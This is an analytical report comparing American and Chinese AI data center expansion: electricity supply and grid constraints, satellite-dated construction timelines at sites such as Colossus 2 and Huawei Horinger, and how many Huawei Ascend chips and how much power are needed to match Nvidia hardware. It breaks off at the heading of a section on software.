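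The United States could also add 200 GW of solar power in five years by installing 40 GW a year. Epoch AI counts this as only 40 GW of usable data center capacity because the panels produce nothing for much of the day. Most of the delay in building solar farms comes from permits and grid connections, so a developer could save time by skipping the grid and combining panels with batteries and some backup gas. Epoch AI cites a proposal that estimates the potential for such systems in the Southwest at more than 1,000 GW and the construction time at about two years. However, every 2 GW of panels would cover an area the size of Manhattan, and Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data center powered mainly this way.

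Epoch AI's boldest suggestion is to run data centers on the grid's spare capacity, which would require no new power plants. Utilities build for the hottest days of the year, so the grid has capacity to spare at most other times. A data center could use that capacity if it agreed to draw less power on the hottest days. Epoch AI cites a study which found that if data centers cut their annual use by 0.25 percent, spread over about 85 hours, the existing system could supply 76 GW more. A 1 percent cut would make room for 126 GW. Google has agreed to such arrangements in Indiana and Tennessee. Epoch AI warns that the estimate may be too optimistic because nobody has tried this at anything like 100 GW. Even where a region has spare capacity, a site needs lines and transformers that can carry the power.

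### What has happened since December 2025

Turbines have become much harder to get. When Epoch AI published its analysis, GE Vernova's backlog ran into 2028. Seven months later, the company was selling slots for 2031. Developers who ordered early will get their turbines, but a new buyer who needs power sooner has to take over another customer's slot, find another manufacturer or use something else, such as fuel cells. Morgan Stanley already counted turbines, fuel cells and nuclear power when it estimated a 32 GW gap, so it doesn't expect them to be enough by 2028.

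Demand has also grown beyond what Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI meant its figure of 100 GW by 2030 to be aggressive for AI, but Morgan Stanley now expects data centers of all kinds to need 160 GW of new power by 2029. Even if the workarounds deliver all the power Epoch AI hoped for, they could still fall short of demand.

Progress on flexible demand has mostly been in plans and rules rather than in practice. The new non-firm services reward data centers for using less power at peak times, which is what Epoch AI's argument requires. But because FERC rejected PJM's October plan, PJM, the country's largest grid operator, is unlikely to have general rules for such loads before the spring of 2027.

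Money doesn't easily overcome local opposition, which Epoch AI's analysis gave little attention. Lichtenberg reports that Morgan Stanley told clients in August 2026 that "capital alone no longer clears a site." Residents object to higher power bills, water use, noise and new transmission lines. According to 龙, 14 state legislatures were considering some form of pause on data centers, and New York had a draft that would halt new projects. Texas's governor ordered an audit of every data center project awaiting a grid connection. Morgan Stanley expected the audit to disrupt schedules more than demand.

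Morgan Stanley finds that opposition grows faster than the size of the project, and some states have begun to set size thresholds. New York uses 50 MW and Maine 20 MW, while Delaware has proposed 100 MW. Developers can stay under these thresholds by building many small sites, which suits inference better than training. They can also address some objections by paying. In July, Virginia's regulator told the utility Dominion Energy to make large new customers pay for the lines and substations built for them, which a company spending $30 billion on a site can afford. Morgan Stanley doesn't expect the federal government to impose a national moratorium.

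Actual delays appear milder than the forecasts of a shortfall suggested. In November 2026, Morgan Stanley estimated that about 5 GW of planned capacity would slip to 2029, roughly a year late (EconoTimes, *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving*, 2026). It expected the large cloud companies to keep most of their spending plans. A year's delay for a small share of the total is close to what Epoch AI predicted.

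In CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, Maryam Cope takes the opposite view from Epoch AI, writing that power, "not silicon," now limits how fast new AI computing can come into use. She also comes close to the offset argument when she suggests that China could train models on larger clusters of weaker chips and accept the inefficiency. But Cope gives no figure for how much American computing a lack of power has delayed. Her argument also doesn't refute Epoch AI's point about cost, because companies that can't get a grid connection are still finding power, though later and at a higher price.

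### China's western power and eastern cities

China's strongest winds and best sunlight are in the north and west, in regions such as Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Xinjiang, but much of its industry and population is near the coast. Grid companies connect these regions to the coast with ultra-high-voltage lines, which run at 800,000 volts or more for direct current and 1,000,000 volts for alternating current. High voltage reduces the energy lost as heat, which rises with the square of the current. Because power is voltage multiplied by current, doubling the voltage halves the current needed to carry the same power and cuts these losses to a quarter.

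The longest of these lines runs about 3,300 km from Xinjiang to Anhui, in eastern China, and can carry 12 GW, enough to supply several of the largest American AI sites. But wind and solar farms are quicker to build than the lines that serve them. When a line is full, operators curtail the farms, which means ordering them to produce less than they could. They also do this when local demand is low and coal plants can't reduce their output any further. In 2024 the government raised its limit on curtailment from 5 percent to 10 percent for provinces with good wind and sun, which let developers keep building ahead of the grid.

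Even a low rate of curtailment wastes a lot of electricity. Chinese wind and solar farms generated about 2,330 TWh in 2025. If operators had curtailed 5 percent of potential output, they would have lost about 120 TWh, roughly four-fifths of what Chinese data centers use in a year.

### Moving data centers to the power

Moving data is easier than moving electricity. In February 2022 China's government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing," a program that steers data centers toward eight national hubs. Several are in the interior, including in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, and others serve the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. A signal in optical fiber covers 2,000 km in about a hundredth of a second. That delay is too long for some financial trading but makes no practical difference to a chatbot user, and training a model involves no waiting users.

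Since 2025, China has also required new data centers at the national hubs to get 80 percent of their electricity from renewable sources. Operators show compliance mainly by buying green certificates, each of which represents one megawatt-hour of renewable generation. A data center can therefore run on coal power at night and still meet the requirement if it buys enough certificates over the year. The rule creates a market for wind and solar farms, but it doesn't force data centers to shut down when the wind drops.

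Under rules from May 2025, a wind or solar farm can supply a single customer directly over a dedicated line. The project must use at least 60 percent of the farm's available output itself, and that power must cover at least 30 percent of the customer's consumption. The customer can draw the rest of its power from the grid. Near Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, the state-owned power company Huadian has built wind turbines, solar panels and batteries as part of a project to supply the Horinger data center cluster. *China Bets on Renewable Energy to Gain an AI Edge* (Liu, 2026) describes this combination as a way to give data centers cheaper and more reliable power.

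The national energy plan for 2026 to 2030, which Beijing released in June 2026, treats "computing power" as an electricity load that planners should match with clean energy. The previous plan listed data centers as infrastructure to build, as Ma (2026) notes in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* Ma, who directs the research center Carnegie China, places the largest data center clusters in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia and reports that more are likely in Qinghai and Xinjiang. All four regions have high curtailment rates. He concludes that Beijing wants data centers to absorb surplus wind and solar power, partly because China's exports of solar panels are causing resentment abroad.

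Ma infers this aim from the plan's wording and the location of the clusters, and he doesn't estimate how much of the surplus data centers could use. Its timing makes the surplus hard to use. If the 120 TWh of curtailed power were available during 2,000 hours of the year, mostly around midday, China would need about 60 GW of data centers to use all of it, more than three times what its data centers draw on average now. Those data centers would also run for the other 6,760 hours, when they would need about 410 TWh from other sources, more than three times the surplus itself. In Inner Mongolia, much of that additional power would come from coal.

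Batteries can move some of the midday surplus into the evening. Data centers could also pause computing when the surplus runs out, but that makes little sense in China, where AI chips are scarcer than power, because it would leave the chips idle. Data centers can therefore absorb only part of China's surplus renewable power. But wind and solar farms backed up by coal plants can supply far more data centers than China has.

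Chinese companies have been slow to take advantage of this. Goldman Sachs estimates that the largest American cloud companies spent about eight times as much on AI infrastructure as the four largest Chinese ones. Ma suggests that Chinese companies spend less because they also rely on state-backed data centers, though he thinks the difference needs more investigation. The chip restrictions, which he doesn't discuss, could also be a reason, but a lack of electricity is unlikely to be one.

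### Which country is short, and for how long

The United States is short of deliverable power. Morgan Stanley's October estimates show developers wanting about 94 GW by 2028, when they can expect 62 GW. For 2029, the estimates show demand of 160 GW and a shortfall of 72 to 77 GW, which leaves a supply of 83 to 88 GW. If supply keeps growing at that rate, it will reach 94 GW in the first half of 2030, about 15 to 18 months late. This rough estimate assumes that the figures from the two October reports are compatible. The delay is longer than Epoch AI's "months" suggests but much shorter than the seven years that a developer might wait for the grid alone. Turbine makers are selling deliveries for 2031, so the gap is unlikely to close before then unless demand slows.

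China has no comparable national gap. A developer at a western hub can draw on nearby wind, solar and idle coal capacity without waiting for a new transmission line to the coast. Power supply is tight on summer evenings in eastern and central provinces, which is a reason to build in the west or install batteries.

But the American shortage is relative to much larger plans. The 62 GW that American developers can expect to add by 2028 is more than three times the average power that all Chinese data centers use today, and slightly more than they would use in 2030 under the higher Chinese forecast.

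## How fast each country builds AI data centers

Satellite images show that China does not build large AI data centers faster than the United States. In both countries, the biggest campuses usually take 15 to 20 months to go from bare land to a first running building, and the American ones then grow several times as fast. This counts against the second premise of the offset argument, that China quickly turns its power into finished data centers. But Chinese developers have less reason to hurry, because they often lack the chips to fill a new building.

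### What counts as build time

Sources measure the build time of a data center between different dates. They may count from when crews clear the land or from months later, when work starts on the building's shell (its frame, walls and roof). They may count to first operation, when the computers in the first building are running, or to full load, when every planned building has all its chips running. After the shell is finished, workers install racks, cooling, power equipment and network cables, a stage called fit-out. Epoch AI dates these steps from satellite images, permits and company statements. For American sites, it allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, or longer if cooling or power equipment is still missing.

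Amazon's campus near New Carlisle, Indiana, runs Amazon's own chips for the AI company Anthropic. Its build time is seven, 16, 32 or 49 months, depending on which start and end dates are used. Construction began in September 2024 and seven of the 30 planned buildings were running within seven months, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). But crews had started clearing the land in February 2024, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) dates the operation of those seven buildings to June 2025, 16 months later. The campus took 32 months to reach its present 1,037 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI expects it to need 49 months to reach 1,925 MW. DataCenterNews described the campus as "fully operational" in October 2025, when it had about a fifth of the power that Epoch AI expects it to have eventually.

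Power figures cause similar confusion because a site's total power includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI usually estimates total power at 1.2 times IT power for Google and Amazon and 1.4 times for other companies. At the higher ratio, a "1 GW" data center may have only about 710 MW for computing.

Common claims about Chinese speed rarely involve land clearing. Caixin Global gives typical construction times of up to 30 months in Europe, 12 to 24 in the United States and six to 12 in China. It also reports that a company can deliver a modular data center in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, in 100 days. Factories make the parts of a modular data center in advance, so the 100 days probably cover little more than assembly on a prepared site. The best-known American claim also leaves out work. Elon Musk's AI company built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, according to Sizzltek's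 *Colossus (supercomputer)*, but built it inside a vacant factory. Musk had heard that a new building would take 18 to 24 months.

### Horinger and two other Chinese campuses

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. Crews began clearing the land in October 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Building 1 was structurally complete in February 2025 and running by June, 20 months after clearing began, with 42 MW of IT power. The next to start, Building 4, came 11 months later, in May 2026. Building 5 followed in August, which brought the campus to 170 MW 34 months after clearing began.

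Building 4's structure was complete in February 2025 apart from several cooling towers, and workers had mostly finished the paving and landscaping by June. Yet the building wasn't fully operational until about May 2026, almost 15 months after the shell was ready. That is three times the fit-out period Epoch AI allows for American sites. The missing towers explain part of the delay, since densely packed AI chips can't run without enough cooling, but not why Huawei waited so long to install them.

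On average, the buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation. Epoch AI estimates about 18 months for a similar building at Huawei's campus in Wuhu, in eastern China. It averages the two figures to forecast that Building 6, which was under construction in August 2026, will open in February 2028. The campus would then have 351 MW.

Huawei has already built more data center capacity at Horinger than it uses. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that the four finished AI buildings have enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment. The fourth was not yet running in September 2026, but they expect it to start by December. Epoch AI estimates that IT power will then reach only 216 MW, because it assumes Huawei will fill about 76 percent of its racks, the reported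 average for data centers in the Horinger area.

Other Chinese companies have built faster than Huawei. VNET, a data center operator, cleared land at Ulanqab in March 2024 and had its first building running in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). Three more buildings opened by December, for a total of 221 MW. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may be the user. Construction is slower in the western part of the campus, where each building is on course to take about two years from clearing to operation. At Zhangbei, in the province around Beijing, Alibaba began groundwork in May 2024. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates that the site had 85 MW running by September 2025 and 169 MW by January 2026.

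### American sites measured the same way

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, began at about the same pace as the Chinese sites. Crews started clearing the land in May 2024, and the first building was fully operational in September 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). Seven more buildings followed within about 13 months, each with 103 MW of IT power. The site had a head start on power because a 200 MW substation had stood there since 2022. On-site gas turbines supplied more power while workers finished a much larger substation.

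Musk's company, formerly xAI and now SpaceXAI, saved time by starting with existing buildings. In April 2024, it began work on Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates that the site had 35 MW running by 11 August and 139 MW by early September. Its substation joined the main grid later, when the site already had 200,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries*.

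For Colossus 2, crews cleared land beside another existing building in February 2025. The site had 239 MW by October and 946 MW by June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). The company put its gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

In the table below, the times for all seven sites start at the first clearing or groundwork. Zhangbei is the smallest site, at 169 MW, so the fourth column gives the time each site took to reach that size.

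| Site | Work began | Months to first operation (IT power then) | Months to at least 169 MW | Later IT power (months since start) | Average MW added per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Oct 2023 | 20 (42 MW) | 34 | 170 MW (34) | 5 |
| VNET Ulanqab | Mar 2024 | 15 (38 MW) | 19 | 221 MW (20) | 11 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | May 2024 | 17 (85 MW) | 20 | 169 MW (20) | 8 |
| New Carlisle | Feb 2024 | 16 (398 MW) | 16 | 1,037 MW (32) | 32 |
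| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | 16 (103 MW) | 19 | 824 MW (29) | 28 |
| Colossus 1 | Apr 2024 | 4 (35 MW) | 10 | 340 MW (15) | 23 |
| Colossus 2 | Feb 2025 | 8 (239 MW) | 8 | 946 MW (16) | 61 |

Data centers took 15 to 20 months to begin operating in China and 16 months in the United States, excluding the two Colossus sites, which used existing buildings. The 15-month figure, for VNET's site, depends partly on Epoch AI's assumption that fit-out took three months. If fit-out took five months, as Epoch AI assumes for American sites, the total would be about 17 months.

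The larger difference is in how much each company builds at once. Amazon opened seven buildings together at New Carlisle, while Huawei opened one at Horinger and the next almost a year later. Over the periods in the table, the American sites added 23 to 61 MW a month and the Chinese sites added 5 to 11 MW.

American developers also build more slowly than their most ambitious claims suggest. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies could build gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less. Epoch AI's usual ratios for converting IT power to total power imply that Colossus 2 passed 1 GW within 16 months, while New Carlisle took about 25 months and Abilene about 29. By the same conversion, VNET's campus would reach about 980 MW in September 2027, 41 months after clearing, if it keeps to Epoch AI's projected schedule.

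Some American projects also fail or change hands. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene, and Lordstown, Ohio, where another Stargate site is under way, has banned future data centers. Long waits for gas turbines will also make the fastest sites harder to copy.

### The largest sites

Epoch AI now ranks Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center by IT power. Earlier in November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. The table lists the current top five and the three Chinese campuses described above.

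| Site | Country | IT power now | Projected IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | US | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| New Carlisle | US | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene | US | 824 MW | 824 MW |
| Meta Prometheus | US | 676 MW | – |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | US | 636 MW | – |
| VNET Ulanqab | China | 221 MW | 700 MW in 2027 |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 170 MW | 351 MW in 2028 |
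| Alibaba Zhangbei | China | 169 MW | 169 MW |

The largest project under construction is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to have 2,263 MW in 2028.

The highest IT power at any single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the highest computing capacity has doubled every seven, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing capacity grows faster because newer chips do more work per watt. Every site that has held the record for computing capacity since August 2024 is American, according to Epoch AI's list, which includes sites owned by Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI. The American site Colossus 1 had 278 MW in February 2025, more than nine months before the Chinese company VNET reached 221 MW.

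Epoch AI says about 80 percent of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors of that size could change the order of the American sites but not close the gap between the countries. If VNET's true figure were its estimate multiplied by 1.4 and Fairwater Atlanta's were its estimate divided by 1.4, the American site would still be almost 50 percent larger.

A more serious possibility is that Epoch AI has missed a large Chinese site. In September 2026 its database covered about 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, and most of the sites were in the United States. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs for sites comparable to Horinger and found only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed its computing power, VNET's campus and Huawei's own campus at Wuhu. They estimate that Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's computing power. The gap in electrical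 power is smaller because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt.

### Chinese gigawatt projects

One site could change this ranking. The AI company Z.ai has finished building a 1 GW data center that uses only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, which cites a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed person. That person didn't give the location, cost or construction time. Z.ai has been on a US trade blacklist since January 2025, so it can't legally buy Nvidia chips. If "1 GW" means total power, the full site would have about 710 MW of IT power and rank fourth in the world. How much of it is running is unknown, so the site is weak evidence of how fast China builds.

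DeepSeek's gigawatt project is at an earlier stage. The company plans to build at Ulanqab and have part of the site running by the end of 2027 or early 2028, Oladimeji (2026) reported. It intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips there for inference, not training, according to TechNode. Epoch AI's forecast for Building 6 at Horinger implies about 1.8 kW per 950DT chip, including its share of the server. At that rate, 160,000 chips would draw about 280 MW, well under half the IT power of a gigawatt site.

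By the end of 2025, Ulanqab had attracted 84 data center projects worth more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion), most of them for AI. Data centers and other internet services there used 4 TWh of electricity in the first half of 2026, up 85 percent from a year earlier, according to Caixin Global. This is an average draw of about 920 MW, up from about 500 MW.

That is rapid growth for a city of fewer than two million people, but not by the standards of the largest American sites. Data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, so Ulanqab's probably have a total capacity of 1.2 to 1.5 GW, including cooling. Colossus 2 alone has about 1.7 GW, also including cooling.

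More than half of Chinese developers' planned data center capacity is now in the north and northwest, according to BloombergNEF research cited in The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities*. Beijing is also drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centers, with at least 80 percent of the technology coming from Chinese suppliers.

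BloombergNEF expects Chinese data centers to use 329 TWh of electricity in 2030, 151 percent more than now. That would require roughly 28 to 38 GW of new capacity, well below the 62 GW that American developers can expect to add by 2028.

### Why some Chinese data centers stand idle

Jensen Huang's remark about empty, fully powered data centers fits reports since 2025 that many inland Chinese sites are little used. Tech Edition's *China builds rival to US Project Stargate* reports that the government wants to link scattered data centers into a national network so that operators can sell their spare capacity. New sites, such as Wuhu on former farmland along the Yangtze, are being built closer to rich cities, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is converting farmland into data centers*.

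A data center described as "idle" may have power but no chips, which points to a chip shortage or a developer who built on speculation. Or it may have chips but no customers, which points to weak demand, a bad location or chips that aren't good enough for the work customers want done.

Poor planning is part of the explanation. Hub status brings investment, which gives local officials a reason to approve projects before they have users. Beijing now requires large projects to get national approval before construction and sets utilization targets for data centers in the hubs. These rules suggest that a chip shortage is not the only problem.

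Data centers far from the coast can still fill up. Alibaba Cloud's data centers in Ulanqab ran out of capacity when demand jumped in late 2023. A remote site is harder to rent out if it has poor network links or only a few thousand chips, which is too few to train a large model. Linking such sites helps mainly with inference.

Demand for AI computing power in China is not weak in 2026, though weak demand may have left some early sites empty. Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because Chinese customers want more than it can make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). After launching its Kimi K3 model, Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, stopped taking new subscribers so that it would have enough computing power for existing ones. China can have both spare halls and a shortage of computing power if it lacks good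 chips installed in large numbers where companies can use them.

### What Chinese buildings wait for

Chips are the missing input at most large new sites. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger's three running buildings hold about 113,000 chips, which works out to roughly 1.5 kW of IT power per chip. At that rate, Z.ai would need 475,000 to 665,000 similar chips to fill its site, depending on whether "1 GW" includes cooling. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025, so this one data center could take 58 to 82 percent of a year's shipments. DeepSeek's schedule also depends on Huawei's chip production, which is limited by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI.

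In some parts of China, however, grid connections take longer to build than the data centers they serve, according to The Star. Building 4 at Horinger also lacked cooling towers for months, though Huawei may have delayed installing them because it had no chips ready.

It is hard to judge how fast China could build if it tried, because a company that expects its chips in 2027 saves money by finishing the building in 2027, and analysts can't tell that choice from slow construction in satellite images. VNET's eastern buildings are the best evidence of how fast Chinese builders can work. They added 183 MW between July and December 2025, or about 37 MW a month, close to the 40 MW a month that New Carlisle averaged after its first buildings opened. With enough chips, Chinese developers could probably keep up with most American ones, but none of their known sites has come near the 61 MW a month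 of Colossus 2.

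## How many weaker chips replace a strong one, and what power they need

Many weak chips can do the work of fewer strong ones, but the number needed depends on the job. In theory, it takes two to seven of Huawei's newest chips to replace one Nvidia B300, a leading chip in American AI data centers, and together they need 1.7 to 5.6 times as much power. Training is near the top of this range, while running finished models can be at the bottom. Poor software or a slow network can make the actual number of chips and amount of power much larger.

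### The substitution formula

The number of chips a job needs depends on how much computing each chip really delivers:

chips needed = target computing power ÷ (peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved)

power needed = chips needed × power per chip

Power per chip here means IT power, which includes the chip's share of the power used by the server and network. In practice, chips run well below their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Engineers call the share of peak speed achieved model FLOPs utilization.

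Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, so their peak speed depends on the number format. 4-bit numbers are precise enough for running many models, but developers mostly train with 8 or 16 bits. Epoch AI puts the peak 4-bit speed of the Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship chip for 2026, at 2 petaflops (2,000 trillion operations per second), and that of the B300 at 13.5 petaflops. If both achieve the same share of their peak, 6.75 Ascends replace one B300. Jensen Huang has spoken of China using four or ten times as many chips, and this ratio falls within that range.

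The Ascends need more power in total, though less per chip. Epoch AI estimates that 330,000 B300s added 707 MW of IT power at Colossus 2, or about 2.1 kW each. The Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory, needs about 1.8 kW. Replacing 100,000 B300s would take 675,000 Ascends and raise the power needed from about 214 MW to 1,200 MW.

These totals change if the two chips reach different shares of their peak speed. If the B300s reached 40 percent and the Ascends only 30 percent, the developer would need 900,000 Ascends and about 1,600 MW.

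The table compares peak speeds in three number formats. The B300's 8-bit speed follows from Epoch AI's count of computing power at Colossus 2. The speed of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, comes from *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

| Number format | B300 (petaflops) | Huawei chip (petaflops) | Huawei chips per B300 | Power compared with B300 |
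|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 13.5 | Ascend 950: 2 | 6.75 | 5.6 times |
| 8-bit | 5 | Ascend 950: 1 | 5 | 4.1 times |
| 16-bit | 2.25 | Ascend 910C: 0.75 | 3 | 2.1 times |

Real performance can be worse than these ratios suggest. On paper, the 910C has 76 percent of the H100's 16-bit speed, so 1.3 of them should replace one H100. If it performs only 60 percent as well, as DeepSeek's researchers found, it takes 1.7.

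### CloudMatrix 384 against Nvidia's rack

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks so they work as one large computer. The closest Nvidia product is the GB200 NVL72, a single rack with 72 chips from the Blackwell generation, which also includes the B300.

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Dylan Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, is the most cited comparison and gives most of the ratios in the table below. The memory totals are each chip's specified memory multiplied by the number of chips. The power totals are based on a SpaceXAI filing, cited by Epoch AI, that puts 110,000 GB200 chips at about 210 MW.

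| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit speed | 300 petaflops | about 183 petaflops | 1.6 |
| Memory | 49 TB | 14 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | about 560 kW | about 137 kW | 4.1 |
| Power per petaflop | 1.9 kW | 0.75 kW | 2.5 |

Patel and colleagues call CloudMatrix "almost double" the speed of the Nvidia rack, but their own power ratios imply that it is about 1.6 times as fast. Huawei's system also has far more memory. Matching only the speed of one Nvidia rack would take about 234 Ascends instead of 384, or 3.3 for each Nvidia chip, and 2.5 times the power.

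Huawei's design makes sense for a country with spare power. Copper cables use little electricity but carry fast signals only a short distance, so Nvidia packs its 72 chips into one rack. Huawei spreads its chips over many racks and connects them with optical fiber, using 6,912 transceivers to convert electrical signals to light and back. Nvidia announced a 256-chip optical system in 2022 but never produced it, because it was too expensive, used too much power and was unreliable.

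Patel and colleagues conclude that China is short of silicon, not electricity, so CloudMatrix's power consumption is "not a limiting factor." Their conclusion supports Huang's claim about efficiency, but not his claim about supply. The analysts also found that Huawei depended on foreign factories for most of the 910C's processors and memory.

### Compute per megawatt at whole sites

The power penalty is about the same for whole data centers as for the two systems. According to Epoch AI, Horinger had 81,000 H100e on 170 MW of IT power in August 2026, or about 480 H100e per megawatt. Colossus 2 had 1,112,000 H100e on 946 MW in June, or about 1,175 per megawatt, 2.5 times as much.

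| Site | Chips | Computing power (H100e) | IT power | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 1,175 |
| Horinger, August 2026 | Ascend 910B and 910C | 81,000 | 170 MW | 476 |
| Horinger Building 6, planned for 2028 | Ascend 950DT | 37,000 | 135 MW | 274 |

The planned building appears less efficient than the existing ones, even though its chips are newer. One reason is that Huawei put less silicon in the 950, which has two processor dies of about 400 square millimeters each, compared with two of about 665 in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies because they are less likely to contain a defect, which matters more now that Huawei depends on SMIC. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan.

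Measuring chips in H100e also puts the 950DT at a disadvantage. Epoch AI rates it at about 0.5 H100e, based on its 8-bit speed. The 910C can't calculate with 8-bit floating-point numbers, so Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed, which gives about 0.76 H100e. The 950DT's rating leaves out its 4-bit speed, its memory, which is 25 percent faster than the 910C's, and its links to other chips, which are 2.5 times as fast. For some work, the new building will probably do more per megawatt than the table suggests. The building's power use is also a forecast.

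To match Colossus 2's June computing power at Horinger's current efficiency, Huawei would need about 2.3 GW of IT power and 1.6 million chips. With the 950DT, it would need about 4.1 GW and 2.3 million chips. Including overhead in the range Epoch AI reports, the larger site would draw 4.9 to 6.1 GW. That is about 5 percent of the average output that the power plants China added in 2025 can produce. But 2.3 million chips is almost three times as many as Huawei shipped that year.

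### Why adding up chips overstates the total

H100-equivalents don't account for the time chips spend waiting for one another, which happens constantly in training. Developers can divide the work by giving groups of chips different text to learn from, assigning different layers of the model to different chips, or splitting the calculations within a layer. Many recent models also use a "mixture of experts," in which each piece of text passes through only a few of the model's many specialized parts, called experts, which are spread across different chips. All of these methods require chips to exchange results.

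Suppose a cluster takes ten seconds for each training step, eight for calculation and two for communication. With twice as many chips, the calculation takes four seconds, but the communication may still take two. The step then takes six seconds, so doubling the chips makes the cluster only about 1.7 times as fast. With 6.75 times as many chips, it would be about 3.1 times as fast. Developers can reduce this loss, up to a point, by processing more text in each step or by calculating and communicating at the same time.

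*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, profiles a job that further trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numerical settings that a model learns. Communication took 52 percent of the chips' working time. Exchanges between chips that shared a layer or processed different text took 25 percent, transfers between layers took 19 percent, and traffic to and from the experts took only 8 percent. The institute credits the fast network for the low share of expert traffic.

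### Scale-up domains and SuperPoDs

A scale-up domain is a group of chips connected by the fastest network in the data center. Links out of the group are much slower. In Nvidia's Blackwell racks, for example, each chip can send 900 GB per second to other chips in the rack but only 100 GB per second to chips outside it. A larger domain can keep more of a job's communication on fast links, and Huawei is most competitive on domain size. The figures below come from Epoch AI.

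| Scale-up domain | Chips | Link speed per chip | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | shipping |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | second half of 2026 |
| Nvidia NVL576 (Rubin Ultra) | 576 | 1.8 TB/s | 2028 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | shipping |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | last quarter of 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 1.1 TB/s | last quarter of 2027 |

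A full Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have as much computing power, counted in H100-equivalents, as about 23 of Nvidia's B300 racks. It would draw about 15 MW, compared with 3.5 MW for the racks together.

The number of chips in a domain doesn't show how well they can communicate. A network is non-blocking if every chip can send data at full speed at the same time. Nvidia's racks and CloudMatrix 384 both have non-blocking networks. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei and the Chinese AI company SiliconFlow, reports that bandwidth falls by less than 3 percent when data travels between servers instead of within one.

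Huawei could not keep this property in a system with 8,192 chips. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods in a SuperPoD. Neighboring chips have short, fast connections, while data for a distant chip passes through several shared links that may be congested. A chip can put data into the network at the listed 1 TB per second, but the data may arrive more slowly. Huawei hasn't published the SuperPoD's bisection bandwidth, which is the rate at which data can pass between one half of the chips and the other. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the SuperPoD's computing power a large training run could use.

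Mixture-of-experts models suit this design better than most models do, because spreading the experts over many chips leaves each chip fewer to store and run. Since the messages between chips are tiny (Huawei says 96 percent are two bytes long), the number of messages a chip can handle per second matters more than the bandwidth of its links.

More chips also mean more failures. If Ascends were as reliable as B300s, a cluster with 6.75 times as many chips would have 6.75 times as many failures, and a single failure can stop an entire training job. Restarts slow training even on Nvidia's hardware. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run on B300s that reached 21 percent of peak speed when running steadily but averaged 18 percent because of slow periods after restarts.

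### The software problem

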